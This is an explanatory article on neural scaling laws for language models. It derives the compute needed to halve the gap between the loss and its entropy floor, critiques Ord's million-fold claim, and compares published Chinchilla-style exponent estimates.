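# The compute cost of closing the remaining loss gap under neural scaling laws

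## Loss, its floor and the power law

Neural scaling laws are empirical formulas that relate a neural network's prediction error to the resources used to train it. For language models, the usual measure of error is the loss, and the resource that matters most here is compute, the total amount of arithmetic that training takes. The loss falls as compute grows over many orders of magnitude (factors of ten), but each further improvement takes more compute than the last. Because text is partly unpredictable, the loss approaches a floor that no model can get below. More training could still reduce the gap between a model's loss and this floor. Estimating the compute needed to close that gap, or judging a claim that models already predict text about as well as anything could, requires a few definitions and one formula.

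### Loss on one word and on many

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. At every position, it gives each token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard definition of loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over positions. This average is called the cross-entropy, and with natural logarithms it is measured in nats. One nat is about 1.44 bits.

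Suppose a document contains the words "She poured herself a cup of coffee", and each word is one token. A model that gives "coffee" a probability of 0.25 after reading the earlier words has a loss of −ln 0.25 = 1.39 nats on that word. The loss would be 0.11 nats at a probability of 0.9 and zero only at a probability of 1. At 0.01, when the model is almost certain the next word is not "coffee", the loss would be 4.61 nats.

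Many papers report perplexity instead, which is e raised to the power of the loss, so "log-perplexity" is another name for the loss. A model with a perplexity of 20 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. The textbook chapter *N-gram Language Models* illustrates this with a toy language of three colour words. A model that gives each colour a probability of one third has a perplexity of 3 on any text, or 1.10 nats per word. A model that gives red a probability of 0.8 and the other two 0.1 each has a perplexity of 1.89 on the text "red red red red blue", or 0.64 nats per word. For simple models trained on 38 million words of the *Wall Street Journal*, the chapter reports a perplexity of 962 (6.87 nats per word) when the model ignores context, 170 (5.14 nats) when it uses the preceding word, and 109 (4.69 nats) when it uses the preceding two.

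If the test text appears in the training data, the measured loss will be artificially low. Two models' perplexities are comparable only if the models share a vocabulary. A long token usually carries more uncertainty than a short one, so equally good models with different vocabularies can have quite different losses per token.

### Why the loss cannot reach zero

*N-gram Language Models* describes a perfect model as one that gives every next word a probability of 1. No such model can exist for real text, because the same opening can continue in more than one way. Suppose writers who reach "a cup of" in the sentence above continue with "coffee" half the time, and with "tea" or "water" a quarter of the time each. The best possible model would assign each word a probability equal to its frequency. The table compares its loss with that of a model whose probabilities are somewhat wrong.

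| Next word | True probability | Model's probability | Perfect predictor's loss (nats) | Model's loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| coffee | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 1.39 |
| tea | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| water | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.39 | 0.69 |
| Average, weighted by true probability | | | 1.04 | 1.21 |

The perfect predictor's average loss, 1.04 nats, is the entropy of the next word. The model's average is 0.17 nats higher. This excess is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the true distribution to the model's, which is the extra loss from predicting with the model's probabilities instead of the true ones. The model has a lower loss than the perfect predictor whenever the next word is "water". Entropy is a lower bound only on the average loss, so a model can score below it by luck on a short piece of text.

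The split holds in general. Write p for the true probabilities and q for the model's, and sum over all possible next tokens. Since ln q = ln p − ln(p/q),

−Σ p ln q = −Σ p ln p + Σ p ln(p/q)

expected loss = entropy + KL divergence

The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when q equals p everywhere. The entropy does not depend on q, so changing the model cannot change it. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) states that this identity is exact for any model and that the entropy is the loss of the best possible predictor. That loss is the floor, or irreducible loss. The gap, or reducible loss, is the loss minus the floor, and it equals the KL divergence provided that the number subtracted is the actual entropy of the text.

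*Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues, 2020) points out that the gap, read as a KL divergence, approximates how much further one could compress the data. In the example, a compression program built on the flawed model would waste 0.17 nats, or about a quarter of a bit, on each such word.

However, this entropy floor depends on the mix of documents and how they are split into tokens, so there is no single floor for all text. It also depends on how much of the preceding text the predictor can use. Cagnetta and colleagues note that the entropy of the next token falls as the context grows longer. For example, someone who has read the whole story may know that the character never drinks coffee, and can rule that word out.

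### Parameters, tokens and compute

Three quantities describe the size of a training run. N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model. D is the number of tokens the model processes in training. C is the compute, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single addition or multiplication.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, derive a simple relation among the three. To predict one token, the computer performs roughly one multiplication and one addition for each parameter, hence 2N operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters after the prediction takes about twice as many, another 4N. The total is 6N per token, and over the whole run

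C ≈ 6ND

The approximation leaves out some computation, mainly a part that grows with context length. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud et al., 2022) compared it with detailed operation counts for six models of 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters, and the counts were between 0.99 and 1.10 times 6ND. Errors of that size are too small to matter in a calculation whose answers differ by factors of ten or more. For Chinchilla, the paper's 70-billion-parameter model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP.

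The same team trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text, and fitted their losses with the formula

L(N,D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

This is often called the Chinchilla formula. E is the floor, the loss that remains when N and D are both unlimited. A/N^α is the penalty for a finite model, since even a perfectly trained network with N parameters can only approximate the true probabilities. B/D^β is the penalty for finite training, which stops after a limited number of steps on a limited sample of text. A and B set the size of the penalties, and the exponents α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. If α were 0.5, quadrupling N would halve the model-size penalty.

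Rosenfeld et al. proposed this form before Chinchilla, in *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (2019). After measuring errors on nine image and language datasets, they modeled error as the sum of a data term, a model-size term and a constant, which they called a good approximation and not the true law. *Information-Theoretic Foundations for Neural Scaling Laws* (2024) gives some theoretical support for separating the data and model terms. It defines reducible error as an average KL divergence and expects one part to come from finite data and another from a finite model. But the five constants come from fitting curves to training runs, and the survey *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), which covers 51 papers on scaling laws, found that this formula is one of several in use.

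If D grows while N stays fixed, the loss levels off at E + A/N^α, which is above the true floor. Rosenfeld and colleagues observed this kind of saturation both when they added data for a fixed model and when they enlarged the model on fixed data. When progress appears to stall, the reason may therefore be only that the model or the dataset is too small.

A training run is compute-optimal if it balances N against D to get the lowest loss from a given amount of compute. Before Chinchilla, developers usually trained very large models on comparatively little text. Gopher, for example, had 280 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla used the same compute budget with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text, and it outperformed Gopher on a wide range of tests.

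Balancing also reduces the formula to one variable. Under the constraint C ≈ 6ND, the best N grows in proportion to C^(β/(α+β)) and the best D in proportion to C^(α/(α+β)). Put these into the two penalties, and both turn out to shrink as the same power of compute. Their sum is the gap:

gap = L − E = K·C^(−γ), with γ = αβ/(α+β)

K is a constant, and γ is the compute exponent. Almost everything about the cost of closing the gap depends on γ.

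### Reading the curve on logarithmic axes

Researchers usually plot scaling laws on logarithmic axes, where equal distances stand for equal ratios: the step from 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP is as wide as the step from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶. Taking logarithms of the last formula gives

log(gap) = log K − γ·log C

which is the equation of a straight line with slope −γ. A straight line on these axes therefore means that each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the gap by the same factor. It does not mean that each tenfold increase removes the same number of nats. The number of nats removed gets smaller every time.

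The total loss shrinks by a smaller proportion than the gap, because it also includes a constant floor. In an invented example, the floor is 2 nats and the gap halves with every hundredfold increase in compute.

| Compute (relative) | Gap (nats) | Total loss (nats) | Slope of the gap since the previous row | Slope of the total loss since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 3.000 | – | – |
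| 100 | 0.500 | 2.500 | −0.151 | −0.040 |
| 10,000 | 0.250 | 2.250 | −0.151 | −0.023 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.125 | 2.125 | −0.151 | −0.012 |

The line for the gap is straight. The line for the total loss starts out shallower and keeps flattening, even though γ stays the same. Any nonzero floor produces this bend, so a bend in a plot of total loss is not by itself evidence that scaling has stopped working. A break is a change in γ, which would bend the line for the gap too.

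Plotting the gap requires an estimate of the floor. If the estimate is too high, the line curves downward, and if it is too low, the line flattens, as it does for the total loss. Henighan and colleagues plotted the gap for images, video and mathematics problems and got lines that were close to straight. For language they plotted only the total loss, because they could not get a meaningful estimate of the entropy from even the largest models of 2020. Kaplan and colleagues had also fitted straight lines to the total loss of language models, with no floor in the formula, though they noted that the curve must flatten before reaching zero. Their exponent describes the slope of the total loss, so it is not interchangeable with γ.

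Power-law learning curves were known before large language models. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (*Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, 2017) found them in machine translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition as the training data grew. Theorists had predicted power laws since the early 1990s, but with steeper exponents than Hestness and colleagues measured. Villalobos (*Scaling laws literature review*, 2023) reviewed dozens of later papers and describes a common shape for the total loss, which starts near the level of random guessing, then follows a power law, and finally levels off at the floor.

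K·C^(−γ) never reaches zero with any finite amount of compute, so "closing the gap" can only mean shrinking it to a chosen size, and that choice is a matter of judgement. Henighan and colleagues called billion-parameter models nearly perfect for 8 × 8 pixel images. Their fitted curve for these images has a floor of 3.13 nats per token. At 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, a tiny fraction of Chinchilla's compute, the gap on that curve is about 0.03 nats, or 1% of the loss. Text is much harder. How much compute would reduce a language model's gap to a given size, and how small would the gap have to be to justify the word "optimal"?

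## Calculating the compute needed to halve the gap

Once γ is known, a single power of two gives the compute needed to halve the gap. The formula for γ comes from finding the best split of a compute budget.

### Finding the best split of a compute budget

A developer with a compute budget C can choose any model size N and number of training tokens D for which 6ND = C, so a larger model must be trained on fewer tokens. The best choice minimises A/N^α + B/D^β. The floor E is the same for every choice, so it does not affect which one is best.

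Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, set out the derivation step by step. Substituting D = C/(6N) leaves one unknown:

gap = A·N^(−α) + B·(6N/C)^β

As N grows, the first term shrinks and the second grows. The gap is smallest where its derivative with respect to N is zero:

−αA·N^(−α−1) + βB·(6/C)^β·N^(β−1) = 0

Multiplying by N and putting D back in gives

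α·(A/N^α) = β·(B/D^β)

The left side measures how much the gap would fall if N grew by a small percentage, and the right side measures how much it would rise because D had to shrink by the same percentage. The two effects cancel at the best split. Only one such split exists because, as *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) points out, the gap plotted against log N is strictly convex and has a single lowest point.

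Solving for N and D gives the compute-optimal frontier, meaning the best split at every budget:

N = G·(C/6)^(β/(α+β))

D = (1/G)·(C/6)^(α/(α+β))

where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)) is a constant. Now put these into the two penalties:

A/N^α = A·G^(−α)·(C/6)^(−αβ/(α+β))

B/D^β = B·G^β·(C/6)^(−αβ/(α+β))

Both contain the same power of C, so their sum is K·C^(−γ) with γ = αβ/(α+β). All the other constants go into K.

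The result assumes that the two penalties are simply added. *Skaling* (2026) proposes raising their sum to a power k before adding the floor. The best split does not change, because whatever minimises the sum also minimises any positive power of it. But the gap now falls as C^(−kγ), which changes the compute needed to halve it. Values of α and β fitted with one formula therefore cannot be used in the other formula's expression for γ.

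### From the exponent to the halving factor

Suppose the gap is to shrink by a factor r, and compute must grow by a factor m to achieve this. Since the gap is proportional to C^(−γ), m^γ = r, and so

m = r^(1/γ)

Halving the gap takes 2^(1/γ) times as much compute, an increase of log₁₀(2)/γ ≈ 0.301/γ orders of magnitude. Closing 90% of the gap divides it by 10 and takes 1/γ orders of magnitude more compute. Closing 99% divides it by 100 and takes 2/γ.

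| γ | Halving factor | Orders of magnitude per halving | Orders to close 90% | Orders to close 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1,048,576 | 6.0 | 20 | 40 |
| 0.10 | 1,024 | 3.0 | 10 | 20 |
| 0.15 | 102 | 2.0 | 6.7 | 13.3 |
| 1/6 | 64 | 1.8 | 6 | 12 |
| 0.20 | 32 | 1.5 | 5 | 10 |

K cancels out, so the halving factor is the same whether the gap is large or small. Lu (2026), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Scaling Laws in AI*, calls the scaling law a "ratio law" for this reason. It relates changes in loss to relative changes in compute and does not assign a fixed level of ability to any compute budget. Lu also distinguishes the number of operations from the electricity and hardware needed to perform them. A halving factor of 64 means 64 times as many operations, but the energy bill would rise by a smaller factor if chips became more efficient in the meantime.

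The halving factor can also be found without calculus. Taking the reciprocal of γ = αβ/(α+β) gives

1/γ = 1/α + 1/β

The two penalties keep a fixed ratio on the frontier, so halving the gap means halving each of them. Halving the model-size penalty takes 2^(1/α) times the parameters, and halving the data penalty takes 2^(1/β) times the tokens. Compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, so the two factors multiply, and the smaller exponent gives the larger factor. If α were 1/3 and β were 1/6, halving the gap would take 8 times the parameters and 64 times the tokens, or 512 times the compute.

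### A worked case with α = β = 1/3

Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue that both exponents are one third for current language models, whatever text the models learn from. Their argument for α starts from a network's shape. They expect part of the gap to be inversely proportional to the network's width and another part to its depth (the number of layers). The number of parameters is roughly proportional to width squared times depth. Doubling both therefore multiplies N by 8 and halves the model-size penalty, which makes α = 1/3. They derive β = 1/3 from the way the softmax, the function that turns a network's outputs into probabilities, slows down learning as predictions become more confident. They present all this as a hypothesis, and other theories tie the exponents to the statistics of the text. Whether or not the theory is right, one third is a convenient value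 for a worked case:

γ = (1/3 × 1/3)/(1/3 + 1/3) = 1/6

halving factor = 2⁶ = 64

Each halving of the gap takes 8 times the parameters and 8 times the tokens. In Liu and Gore's account, the larger network is twice as wide and twice as deep.

With equal exponents, the best number of tokens per parameter is the same at every compute budget. Schaeffer and colleagues put it at about 20 after refitting the Chinchilla data. In the example used here, a model with 10 billion parameters is trained on 200 billion tokens and has a hypothetical gap of 0.4 nats. The rest follows from the formula.

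| Halvings | Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Gap (nats) | Nats gained in this step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 billion | 200 billion | 1.2 × 10²² | 0.400 | – |
| 1 | 80 billion | 1.6 trillion | 7.7 × 10²³ | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 2 | 640 billion | 12.8 trillion | 4.9 × 10²⁵ | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 3 | 5.1 trillion | 102 trillion | 3.1 × 10²⁷ | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| 4 | 41 trillion | 819 trillion | 2.0 × 10²⁹ | 0.025 | 0.025 |

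Closing 90% of the gap takes between three and four halvings. This requires 1,000 times the parameters and 1,000 times the tokens, so a million times the compute, or 1.2 × 10²⁸ FLOP for this model. Closing 99% requires a million times more compute again, or 1.2 × 10³⁴ FLOP. These estimates don't consider whether enough text and chips exist.

The last column of the table shows diminishing returns more clearly than the halving factor does. Each step multiplies compute by 64 but gains half as many nats as the one before, so the compute used per nat gained rises 128-fold from one step to the next. Proportional progress is steady, with each doubling of compute removing 11% of the remaining gap and each tenfold increase removing 32%.

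These compute estimates assume that parameters and tokens grow together. When α = β, the two penalties are equal on the frontier, so each accounts for half of the gap. If the developer of the 10-billion-parameter model added only tokens, the model's gap would approach 0.2 nats but never reach it, so no finite number of tokens would halve the gap even once.

Smaller departures from the best split matter much less. Developers often train a model that is smaller than the compute-optimal one on more text, because a small model takes less compute to run. Suppose the model has a tenth of the best number of parameters and ten times the best number of tokens. The model-size penalty is then 2.15 times as large and the data penalty 0.46 times as large, which makes the gap 31% larger. Making up for that would take about 5 times the compute (1.31⁶). If the developer keeps the same proportions at larger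 budgets, this factor of 5 stays the same, so halving the gap still takes 64 times the compute.

### Ord's million-fold claim

*The Scaling Paradox* (Forethought, 2025), an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, gives a much higher figure, stating that halving a language model's error takes a million times the compute. This is Ord's main example in arguing that AI's progress, though impressive over time, has been poor relative to the resources spent.

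The number comes from a chart by Kaplan and colleagues, on which the loss falls from about 6 nats to about 3 as compute rises from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻¹ petaflop/s-days. A petaflop/s-day is 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The line on the chart follows the formula

L = (3.1 × 10⁸/C)^0.050

with C in petaflop/s-days. At the two ends of Ord's range it gives 5.95 and 2.98 nats. Halving L takes 2^(1/0.050) = 2²⁰ times the compute, which is 1,048,576. Ord's arithmetic is correct.

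However, L in this formula is the total loss, and the formula has no floor. Halving the total loss and halving the gap are different tasks. Suppose the floor is 2 nats and γ is 1/6. A model with a loss of 6 nats has a gap of 4. Halving its total loss to 3 nats would cut the gap from 4 to 1, which is two halvings of the gap, at a cost of 64² = 4,096 times the compute. In general, halving a total loss L multiplies compute by

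((L − E)/(L/2 − E))^(1/γ)

and this multiple depends on where the model starts.

| Total loss at the start (nats) | Gap at the start | Gap once the total loss has halved | Compute to halve the total loss | Compute to halve the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 6 | 2 | 729× | 64× |
| 6 | 4 | 1 | 4,096× | 64× |
| 5 | 3 | 0.5 | 46,656× | 64× |
| 4.2 | 2.2 | 0.1 | about 113 million× | 64× |
| 4 or less | 2 or less | zero or negative | impossible | 64× |

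The floor and exponent here are illustrative, so the table cannot show that a million is the wrong multiple for the range Ord looked at. It does show that no single multiple of compute can keep halving the total loss, because once the loss is down to twice the floor, no amount of compute can halve it again. The gap between the loss and the floor can always be halved, and each halving takes the same multiple of compute.

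Ord put the claim differently in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, saying that a million times the compute halves "the amount of this error that's remaining", that a second halving would take another million, and that at a third "probably it's game over". The factor of a million still comes from halving the total loss, although "remaining" suggests the gap. If Kaplan and colleagues' formula held, the second halving would bring the loss to about 1.5 nats at 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the third to about 0.75 nats at 8.6 × 10³⁰. Ord seems to mean that the third would be unaffordable. If the floor for that text is above 0.75 nats, no amount of compute would achieve it.

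Applying the million-fold figure to the gap amounts to setting γ = 0.05. Compared with γ = 1/6, that overstates the compute needed for a single halving by a factor of about 16,000, and it raises the compute increase needed to close 90% of the gap from 6 orders of magnitude to 20. The two calculations are easy to confuse because both involve a million-fold increase in compute, which halves the total loss in Ord's calculation but closes 90% of the gap in the worked case.

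The choice of measure also changes how past progress looks, because a small reduction in the total loss can be a large share of the remaining gap. According to the essay, GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 (successive OpenAI models) used 4 × 10²¹, 3 × 10²³ and 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute, so each used about 70 times as much as the one before. Multiplying compute by 70 lowers the total loss by 19% under Kaplan and colleagues' formula, and cuts the gap by 51% if γ = 1/6. The 51% figure is only a rough guide to these models because it assumes compute-optimal training, and GPT-3's developers used far less text than is optimal under the Chinchilla analysis.

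Much of Ord's argument still holds after the correction. He defines accuracy as one divided by the loss, and calculates that compute grows as the 20th power of accuracy, parameters as the 13th and tokens as the 11th. If accuracy is instead one divided by the gap, the worked case gives the 6th power for compute and the 3rd for both parameters and tokens. These powers are much lower, but a task whose compute grows as the 6th power of the required accuracy still takes a great deal of compute to do well. Ord remarks that powers above 3 are rare in computer science. *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread with Toby Ord* quotes his later summary that there are steady gains, "but they are coming from exponentially increasing inputs". That is true of any power law in the gap, if a steady gain means removing the same proportion of the gap each time.

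### Why the Chinchilla curve bends

Ord concludes that the Chinchilla results are less encouraging than those of Kaplan and colleagues. Hoffmann and colleagues plotted the lowest loss they reached at each level of compute. On logarithmic axes, the points form a curve that flattens as compute increases, whereas Kaplan and colleagues had drawn a straight line. Ord infers that the relation is not a power law and that the resources required grow faster than any polynomial in accuracy.

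This is right for the total loss. Rearranging the law for the gap gives the compute needed to reach a loss L:

C = (K/(L − E))^(1/γ)

As L approaches E, the required compute grows without limit, but Ord's accuracy, 1/L, approaches the finite value 1/E. Any fixed power of 1/L also stays finite, so it cannot match the growth in compute.

But any floor bends the total loss in this way, so the bend is weak evidence of how good the scaling is. With a far better training method, where γ = 1, doubling the compute would halve the gap. The total loss would still flatten on the same axes, and it would get close to the floor sooner.

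Liu and Gore used a reconstruction of the Chinchilla data to test whether subtracting the floor straightens the line. They grouped training runs with similar compute, found the model size with the lowest loss in each group, and subtracted an estimated floor. The remaining loss was consistent with C^(−1/6) scaling. They found the same in Farseer, a separately trained family of models. These results give only limited support for a constant γ, because Liu and Gore fixed the exponents at their theoretical values and chose the floor that fitted best under that assumption.

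Hoffmann and colleagues also noticed that the best model size grew more slowly at high compute than a power law would predict. No choice of floor could produce this slowdown, because E drops out of the calculation of the best split. Liu and Gore, however, found that the best model size in the same data grew roughly as C^(1/2), with no obvious need for a correction. If the slowdown is real, the formula behind γ is only approximate, and a halving factor measured on small models may be wrong for large ones.

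## Choosing an exponent

Published compute exponents for language models range from 0.05 to about 0.21. The lowest exponent gives a halving factor of about a million, and the highest gives 26. Much of the spread in exponents arises because some studies fitted the gap and others fitted the total loss.

### What Kaplan and Chinchilla disagreed about

Kaplan and colleagues trained models with 768 parameters to 1.5 billion parameters on 22 million to 23 billion tokens of WebText2, a collection of web pages linked from Reddit. Their compute exponent of 0.050 describes the total loss. Hoffmann and colleagues trained larger models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. Most of their models had over 500 million parameters, while many of Kaplan and colleagues' had under 100 million. The fit published by Hoffmann and colleagues has α = 0.34, β = 0.28 and a floor of 1.69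 nats.

Kaplan and colleagues found that the best model size grows with compute C as C^0.73, so with ten times the compute, a model should have 5.4 times the parameters and train on only 1.9 times the tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues found an exponent close to 0.5, so both should grow by a factor of about 3.2. The two teams also reported very different exponents for the loss itself.

The power β/(α+β) determines the best split of compute between model size and data, and it depends only on the ratio of α to β. The exponent γ, which determines how fast the loss gap shrinks as compute grows, also depends on how large α and β are. If both are 0.2, the split is even and halving the gap takes 1,024 times the compute. If both are 0.4, the split is still even, but halving the gap takes only 32 times the compute. Researchers can therefore find the best split without learning much about γ.

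### Why the recommended splits differed

*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) traces most of the disagreement over how to split compute between model size and data to how each team counted parameters. Kaplan and colleagues left out the embedding parameters, which turn each token in the vocabulary into a list of numbers that the network can process. These are a negligible part of a large model but most of a very small one. By the paper's approximation, a model with 1 million non-embedding parameters has 5.7 million in total, and one with 100 million has 122 million in total. A 100-fold increase on Kaplan's count is therefore only a 21-fold increase in the total, which makes the best model size seem to grow faster with compute than it does.

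To test this explanation, Pearce and Song used the Chinchilla formula to generate artificial loss curves for 20 models in Kaplan's size range, and counted parameters as Kaplan had. The best model size then grew as C^0.74 with Hoffmann and colleagues' constants, and as C^0.78 with corrected constants. They also trained five models with 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters, and found an exponent of 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings.

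*Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, by Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, investigated the same disagreement with over 900 training runs of models with 5 to 901 million parameters. They reproduced Kaplan's set-up and then corrected it in stages. On RefinedWeb, a large web dataset, the reproduction gave an exponent of 0.835. Extrapolating that fit to Chinchilla's compute budget gives a recommended model size of about 3 trillion parameters, compared with Chinchilla's actual 70 billion.

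The first correction was to count the computation in the output layer, which scores every token in the vocabulary. Kaplan's formula left this out, and for the smallest models it was about 90% of the total. Counting it lowered the exponent to 0.706 and the recommended model size to 787 billion parameters.

The next correction concerned the learning rate, which sets how far each training step adjusts the parameters. Training usually starts with a warm-up, in which the learning rate gradually rises. Kaplan and colleagues used a warm-up of 3,000 steps, or about 1.6 billion tokens, for models of every size. For small models, this was often as long as the entire optimal training run, so they had to process extra tokens to complete it. Larger budgets then seemed to need few additional tokens, and most of the added compute went into model size. When Porian and colleagues shortened the warm-up for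 smaller models, the exponent fell to 0.602 and the recommended model size to 292 billion parameters.

Hoffmann and colleagues had instead blamed the gradual lowering of the learning rate after the warm-up. Kaplan's schedule spread this decline over about 131 billion tokens, so shorter runs ended before the rate had fallen much, and their losses were higher than necessary. But when Porian and colleagues matched the decline to the length of each run, the exponent fell only to 0.571.

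The remaining difference came from tuning. Kaplan and colleagues usually trained with batches of about half a million tokens, which left small compute-optimal models with only a few hundred parameter updates. Porian and colleagues tuned the batch size, the learning rate and one other training setting separately for each model size. This gave an exponent of 0.497 and a recommended model size of 77 billion parameters, both close to Chinchilla's. They kept the learning rate constant after the warm-up, so the result is strong evidence against Hoffmann and colleagues' explanation.

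The two investigations differ on how much parameter counting matters, partly because they tried to explain different exponents. Kaplan and colleagues first measured an exponent of 0.88, then lowered it to 0.73 after correcting for batch size. Pearce and Song explained the 0.73 figure, while Porian and colleagues started from 0.88. Both investigations support the roughly even split, and all the causes they identify matter less as models grow.

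### Why the loss exponents differed

Pearce and Song used the same kind of simulation to study the loss. They started from two versions of the Chinchilla formula, with γ equal to 0.155 and 0.178, and again generated losses for models of Kaplan's sizes without counting embeddings. They then fitted a power law with no floor. The exponents came out at 0.066 and 0.069, close to the 0.057 that Kaplan and colleagues had measured at a fixed batch size. (Their 0.050 is for a batch size small enough to avoid wasting compute.)

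If the gap shrinks with a γ of 0.155 or 0.178, we would therefore expect an exponent of about 0.06 for the total loss. Kaplan's 0.050 describes the total loss too, so it is not a pessimistic estimate of γ and does not belong in an average with the others.

Some researchers still fit the loss without a floor. *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compares several types of language model by fitting straight lines to the logarithm of total loss against the logarithm of compute. This can be reasonable for comparing models over the same range of compute, but it does not estimate γ.

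### Refitting the Chinchilla data

Hoffmann and colleagues' published exponents give

γ = (0.34 × 0.28)/(0.34 + 0.28) = 0.154

and a halving factor of about 91. Less heavily rounded values, 0.3392 and 0.2849, give 0.155 and 88.

However, the published values appear to be wrong. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered 245 of the original data points from a chart, reading each model's loss from the colour of its dot. It excluded five runs with unusually high losses and very few tokens per parameter, and fitted the same formula to the other 240. The fit gave α = 0.348 and β = 0.366, each with a standard error of 0.02, and E = 1.82. These values give a γ of 0.178 and a halving factor of 49.

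The published formula missed the recovered losses by 0.05 nats on average, but reading losses from colours introduces an error of at most about 0.015 nats. The formula also implied that the best model for Chinchilla's budget would train on about 70 tokens per parameter. Hoffmann and colleagues used 20, in line with their other two methods, and the new fit also gives about 20. Hoffmann and colleagues also reported an implausibly narrow range, 0.454 to 0.455, for the exponent governing the best model size. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such precision would take about 600,000 training runs, and Hoffmann's team probably did fewer than 500.

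Almost all of the change in γ comes from β. Halving the data penalty takes about 12 times as many tokens with the published β and 6.7 times as many with the new one. The new β is sensitive to a few runs. Restoring the five excluded points raises it to 0.45, which increases γ to about 0.197 and lowers the halving factor to 34. In a summary of the work, Besiroglu and colleagues list several studies that relied on the faulty values, including some by their own organisation, Epoch AI. Any compute estimate that uses α = 0.34 and β = 0.28 should be recalculated.

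Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, fitted the formula to 54 of Hoffmann and colleagues' runs on C4, another web dataset. They required α and β to be equal because Hoffmann and colleagues had found an even split on that dataset. The fitted floor was 1.87 nats and the shared exponent was 0.353, which gives a γ of 0.176 and a halving factor of 51. As a check, they calculated the best model size for Gopher's compute budget and got 70 billion parameters, close to Hoffmann and colleagues' own estimate of 73 billion for C4. That supports the fitted split but provides little evidence about γ.

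In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) question the Chinchilla formula itself. They trained a small neural network to predict the loss from N and D, using the 240 points that Besiroglu and colleagues had kept. On points held back from the fit, the network's squared error was roughly half that of the formula. They used the network to find the lowest loss at each compute budget, which gave a γ of 0.16 and a halving factor of 76. When they fitted a separate data curve for each model size, β mostly fell between 0.3 and 0.6. If β varies that much, γ is only an average over the range of the data. The neural network fits better inside that range, but its flexibility does not help it extrapolate further.

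The estimates of 0.16, 0.176 and 0.178 agree well but are not independent. All three use training runs that Hoffmann and colleagues carried out by 2022, so any faults in how that team trained its models would affect all three.

### Exponents from other training runs

New training runs have produced a wider range of values. Porian and colleagues fitted a power law with a floor to the lowest losses in their tuned experiments, and got an exponent of 0.106 and a floor of 2.01 nats. Adding one measurement changed these to 0.096 and 1.78, and adding a second changed them to 0.092 and 1.68. All three curves passed close to the loss of a larger model they trained as a test. The halving factors range from about 690 to 1,870, far above the Chinchilla estimates.

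One reason to give these values less weight is that the runs used at most about 8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP each, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues' comparisons at fixed compute went up to 3 × 10²¹. Another is that the runs used a constant learning rate, and Porian and colleagues note that lowering the rate during training seems to make the loss fall faster as compute grows. But the models were more carefully tuned than most, so a γ of about 0.1 cannot be dismissed.

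Barkeshli and colleagues' own experiments, by contrast, produced a high exponent. They trained two-layer models on educational web pages, with just 100 tokens of context. Fitting the Chinchilla formula gave α = 0.365, β = 0.503 and a floor of 2.80 nats, for a γ of 0.212 and a halving factor of 26. Part of this floor is uncertainty that a model with a longer context could remove, so the exponent describes progress toward an easier target than the one large models face.

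A single exponent may not fit other recent data. In *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum*, Ferbach, Paquette and colleagues (2026) compared optimizers on models of 45 million to 2.6 billion parameters. They fitted the loss with a floor and two power-law terms with different exponents. As compute grows, the term with the larger exponent shrinks faster, so the other gradually makes up most of the gap. Each halving of the gap then takes a larger multiple of compute than the one before, so a multiple measured on small models would be too low for large ones.

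The table compares the fits that give a single exponent, along with the theoretical value that Liu and Gore propose.

| Study | Basis | γ | Halving factor | Orders of magnitude to close 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | WebText2, models up to 1.5 billion parameters | not measured (0.050 for total loss) | not measured (about 1 million for total loss) | not measured |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, as published | MassiveText, models up to 16 billion parameters | 0.154 | 91 | 6.5 |
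| Besiroglu and colleagues | 240 of Hoffmann and colleagues' runs | 0.178 | 49 | 5.6 |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 54 of Hoffmann and colleagues' runs on C4 | 0.176 | 51 | 5.7 |
| Barkeshli and colleagues, neural network fit | The same 240 runs | 0.16 | 76 | 6.3 |
| Barkeshli and colleagues, own runs | Two-layer models, educational web pages | 0.212 | 26 | 4.7 |
| Porian and colleagues | RefinedWeb, models up to 901 million parameters | 0.092–0.106 | 690–1,870 | 9.4–10.9 |
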